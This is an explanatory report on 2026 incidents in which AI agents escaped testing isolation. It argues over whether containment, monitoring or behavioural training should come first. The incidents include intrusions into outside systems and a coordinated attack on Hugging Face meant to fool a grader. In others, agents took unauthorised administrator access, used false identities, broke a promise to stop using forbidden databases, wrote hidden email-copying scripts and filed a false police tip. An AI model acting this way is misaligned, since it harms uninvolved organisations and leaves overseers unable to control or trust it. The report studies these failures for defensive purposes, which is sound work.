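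A small change to the instructions worked much better. Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays from shortly after the target shut down, the model gave up every time within four turns. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had no such option and broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort.

Impossible tasks contributed to other incidents too. According to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of nearly 900 security puzzles, a fifth of which no model had solved. Search Engine Journal reports that many of the milder cases Anthropic disclosed in October began with unclear or impossible tasks. In one, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool and ran its own commands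 on the university's server to finish the calculation.

Anthropic now asks testing partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution before they run it. Checking that a task can be done and giving the agent a way to stop if it can't may both make misbehaviour rarer without retraining. A developer can check its own tests, but customers will always give agents some tasks that turn out to be impossible, so for them it matters more that the agent has a way to stop.

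### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, appears to have been the most damaging of these incidents. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. The attackers compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The company had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to The New Indian Express.

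The agents attacked to find out how an automated grader worked, so that they could deceive it more convincingly. The large loss came from this preparation, and it fell on a company that had no part in the test. Someone estimating the severity of a false test score in advance might have put it near zero. The harm from a deception can therefore depend more on which systems the agent can reach than on the importance of the lie.

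The New Indian Express article, an opinion piece that draws on the investigations, describes an earlier training run at OpenAI in which agents gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six. OpenAI noticed them only when they crashed a server. Some days after the attack on Hugging Face, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and credentials for the tool that monitored its security. Barings had made a similar mistake when it let Leeson keep the records of his own trades.

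A cap on each agent would have been a weak defence here. With a limit of $100,000 of damage per agent, 700 agents acting together could still do $70 million of damage. Testing the agents one at a time could also have missed the danger, because the attack depended on their cooperation.

### Defences at the receiving end

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident involving Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a security test, without its usual cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. It reportedly used false identities, which makes this one of the clearer deceptions of the year. It also offered code to a software project, but the project's human maintainer refused it.

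Human approval worked as it should here, but Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. The maintainer may have had an advantage, because maintainers of public software expect to check a stranger's contribution, while the testers were clicking through requests from an assistant that had behaved well until then.

A filter also limited the harm in Philadelphia. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip in the voice of someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.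 The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators.

Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Misleading a murder inquiry also would not have helped Claude with its task, so the tip is closer to a reckless error than to deception. But an investigator who acted on it would have wasted as much time as if it had been a deliberate lie.

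The police have not explained why their filter caught the tip, and one success is compatible with almost any probability of missing a tip, so there is no way to know whether the filter would catch the next one.

A maintainer can refuse code before it does harm, but nobody can undo the disclosure of private records. TechRadar lists the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, among the systems that agents reached. For patients' records in a portal like this, a cap works only if it keeps the agent out or limits how many records it can open.

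### A broken promise and some unused scripts

One OpenAI case looks more like ordinary human deception. A researcher told an agent to solve a training problem without outside help. The agent agreed in the chat to stop accessing unauthorised databases, then started again, according to Hindustan Times' *AI security needs to get much more robust*, an editorial on OpenAI's disclosures.

If the agent planned to continue when it made the promise, it deceived the researcher. It may instead have lost track of the instruction, as Mythos 5 often did within three turns. The researcher could not have told which from the chat. In either case, the promise provided no protection, but blocking the agent's connection would have worked.

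On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after its context, the material it was working from, had been reset, but it never ran them or sent an email. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material a model reads).

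If OpenAI is right, training against one danger produced another, much as Anthropic's reward for honesty taught a model to add too many caveats. Choosing a model with more safety training would not have prevented this, but a company could have prevented any loss by blocking the agent from emailing unapproved addresses. Since the agent never tried to run the scripts, the case doesn't show whether OpenAI's existing limits would have stopped it.

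### Weeks and months before anyone knew

None of the organisations affected by Anthropic's first three incidents had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune. Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to search old transcripts. It found the January incident only in August, while collecting material for METR.

Anthropic discovered the false police tip after 72 days and took another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar.

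Delays this long would make many reversibility requirements almost useless. If the payments company took 72 days on average to discover a bad payment, holding each payment for five days would stop less than 7% of the bad ones. The agent would deceive about 20 more times during those 72 days. Anthropic's models had not tried to hide what they did, so a deceptive agent could take even longer to catch.

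The TechRadar article recommends that the system receiving an agent's requests keep its own log that the agent cannot alter, and that staff treat the agent's account of its work as a claim to check. It also recommends keeping these logs long enough to investigate late warnings, because a company that deletes its logs after 60 days would have nothing left to examine when a warning arrived on day 84.

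### What the case reports leave out

These incidents are a poor sample of AI deception. They are known because companies disclosed them or outsiders noticed them, so the most successful deceptions are the least likely to be included. Successful safeguards also tend to go unreported, whether a bank rejects an improper transfer or a developer's training prevents the attempt. A list of incidents can therefore make both caps and training look less effective than they are.

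Most of the cases also come from training or testing, often with safeguards switched off so that researchers could measure what a model could do. Security exercises reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and developers run them thousands of times. Recklessness explains most of the cases better than deception does. The cases show how much damage an agent can do when isolation fails, but they are weak evidence of how often a company's agent will lie to it.

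A company's explanation of its own incidents can change. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks. Its other recent work on the company addresses different questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.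 According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR report of 5 November examined how AI speeds up Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

### The argument for containment first

In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it had previously done only for some high-risk ones. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch the kinds of behaviour it had disclosed. An open letter on containment followed on 13 October. That month, the US standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) also published a guide to preventing and responding to incidents when training and testing highly capable agents.

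The main reason to begin with containment is that a boundary outside the model works regardless of the model's goals. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* adds that an agent should not gain permission just because it judges an action useful for its task, and that payments or transfers of sensitive data should need further authorisation. Closing the connection that Anthropic's models had used also did not require better honesty training.

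Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* goes further and treats the models' motives as largely irrelevant. It argues that the agents had no malicious intent and pursued their assigned goals in environments that proved less reliable than expected. But it also states that Anthropic's model believed it was in an isolated environment, which is close to the explanation Anthropic later withdrew. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and attacked anyway, so the unreliable environment can explain only part of what happened.

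A related view is that developers failed to say what was off limits. Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, by a scholar of technology law, argues that software with a fixed goal and no stated limits will pursue every available option. This fits Anthropic's exercises, whose prompts set no limits. It fits less well with another of the October cases, in which someone had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Disabling the submit button would have worked better than the instruction.

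Containment is easiest when an agent doesn't need internet access. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and adapted others so that it could keep its models offline during tests. It announced no change to web access in its customer products, presumably because customers want agents that can use the web. Its strictest limits therefore don't cover the agents that companies rely on for real work.

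People also tire of limits on AI agents. In August 2025, Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argued that society should avoid giving agents much power and should supervise them as employers supervise staff. Its author admitted that he had soon let a coding agent run many common commands without asking, because he often didn't understand its requests and found them annoying. He thought better supervision methods could solve this.

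The October guide is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. TechRadar's author objects that none of the outside victims was doing either when an agent reached it. He also notes that the guide's definition of an incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection. His company would benefit if more businesses worried about this, but his objection is sound, since outsiders' defences did much to limit the damage.

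### The argument that containment is not enough

Anthropic does not regard its own cut-off as sufficient. It wrote in September that secure infrastructure is one of several necessary layers, and that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." Its incidents are good evidence for this. The company and its partner both wrongly believed the models were isolated. A model that had stayed within the limits of the exercise would have done no harm with the connection it found.

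Anthropic also argues that containment and monitoring do not address why a model took a dangerous action. If a developer repairs only the boundary, the same tendency remains in every copy of the model, including those used by customers with weaker boundaries. The British test also counts against relying on isolation alone, because the agent had internet access by design. Most useful agents will have some outside access, as a payments agent must have to reach the bank.

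Verma (2026) raises the separate problem of detection in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology. AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but in her view the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do. The long delays in discovery support her view. A company that doesn't know its boundary has failed will not repair it or stop the agent.

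Earlier in 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, also from the Institute for Security and Technology, had proposed a scale of five warning levels. Evidence of strategic concealment appears at the fourth level, together with widespread incidents in real use and measurable harm. Concealment is an awkward warning sign, though, because it is detected later in agents that are better at it.

Supporters of containment can reply that good behaviour is even harder to verify than a boundary. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 had problems this severe, and the company says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. Homeland Security Newswire therefore recommends that organisations give agents no access to their systems until a drill has shown that the agents stop when told to, including when they work in teams. An organisation can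 run such a drill without knowing an agent's values, but the agent might obey in a drill and not in an emergency.

Boundaries are also hard to verify. The SC Media commentary comes from a company whose researchers had presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools. In those cases, trusted software outside the sandbox acted on what the restricted agent had produced. The author concludes that the boundary must include every system that might trust an agent's output. For a deceptive agent, this would include the staff who read its reports, whom a network setting cannot isolate.

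The incidents support putting containment first in testing, since most tests can run offline and an accidental connection was enough to cause real break-ins. The case is less clear for agents that need access to do their work, because a company can cap what an agent does but still depends on how it behaves below the cap.

Anthropic's plan to restore internet access also depends on showing that its monitoring is reliable. In the company's tests, its new measures blocked every case it disclosed in October. But even if they had blocked all of the roughly 30 cases from the four companies in testing, they could still miss nearly 10% of similar cases.
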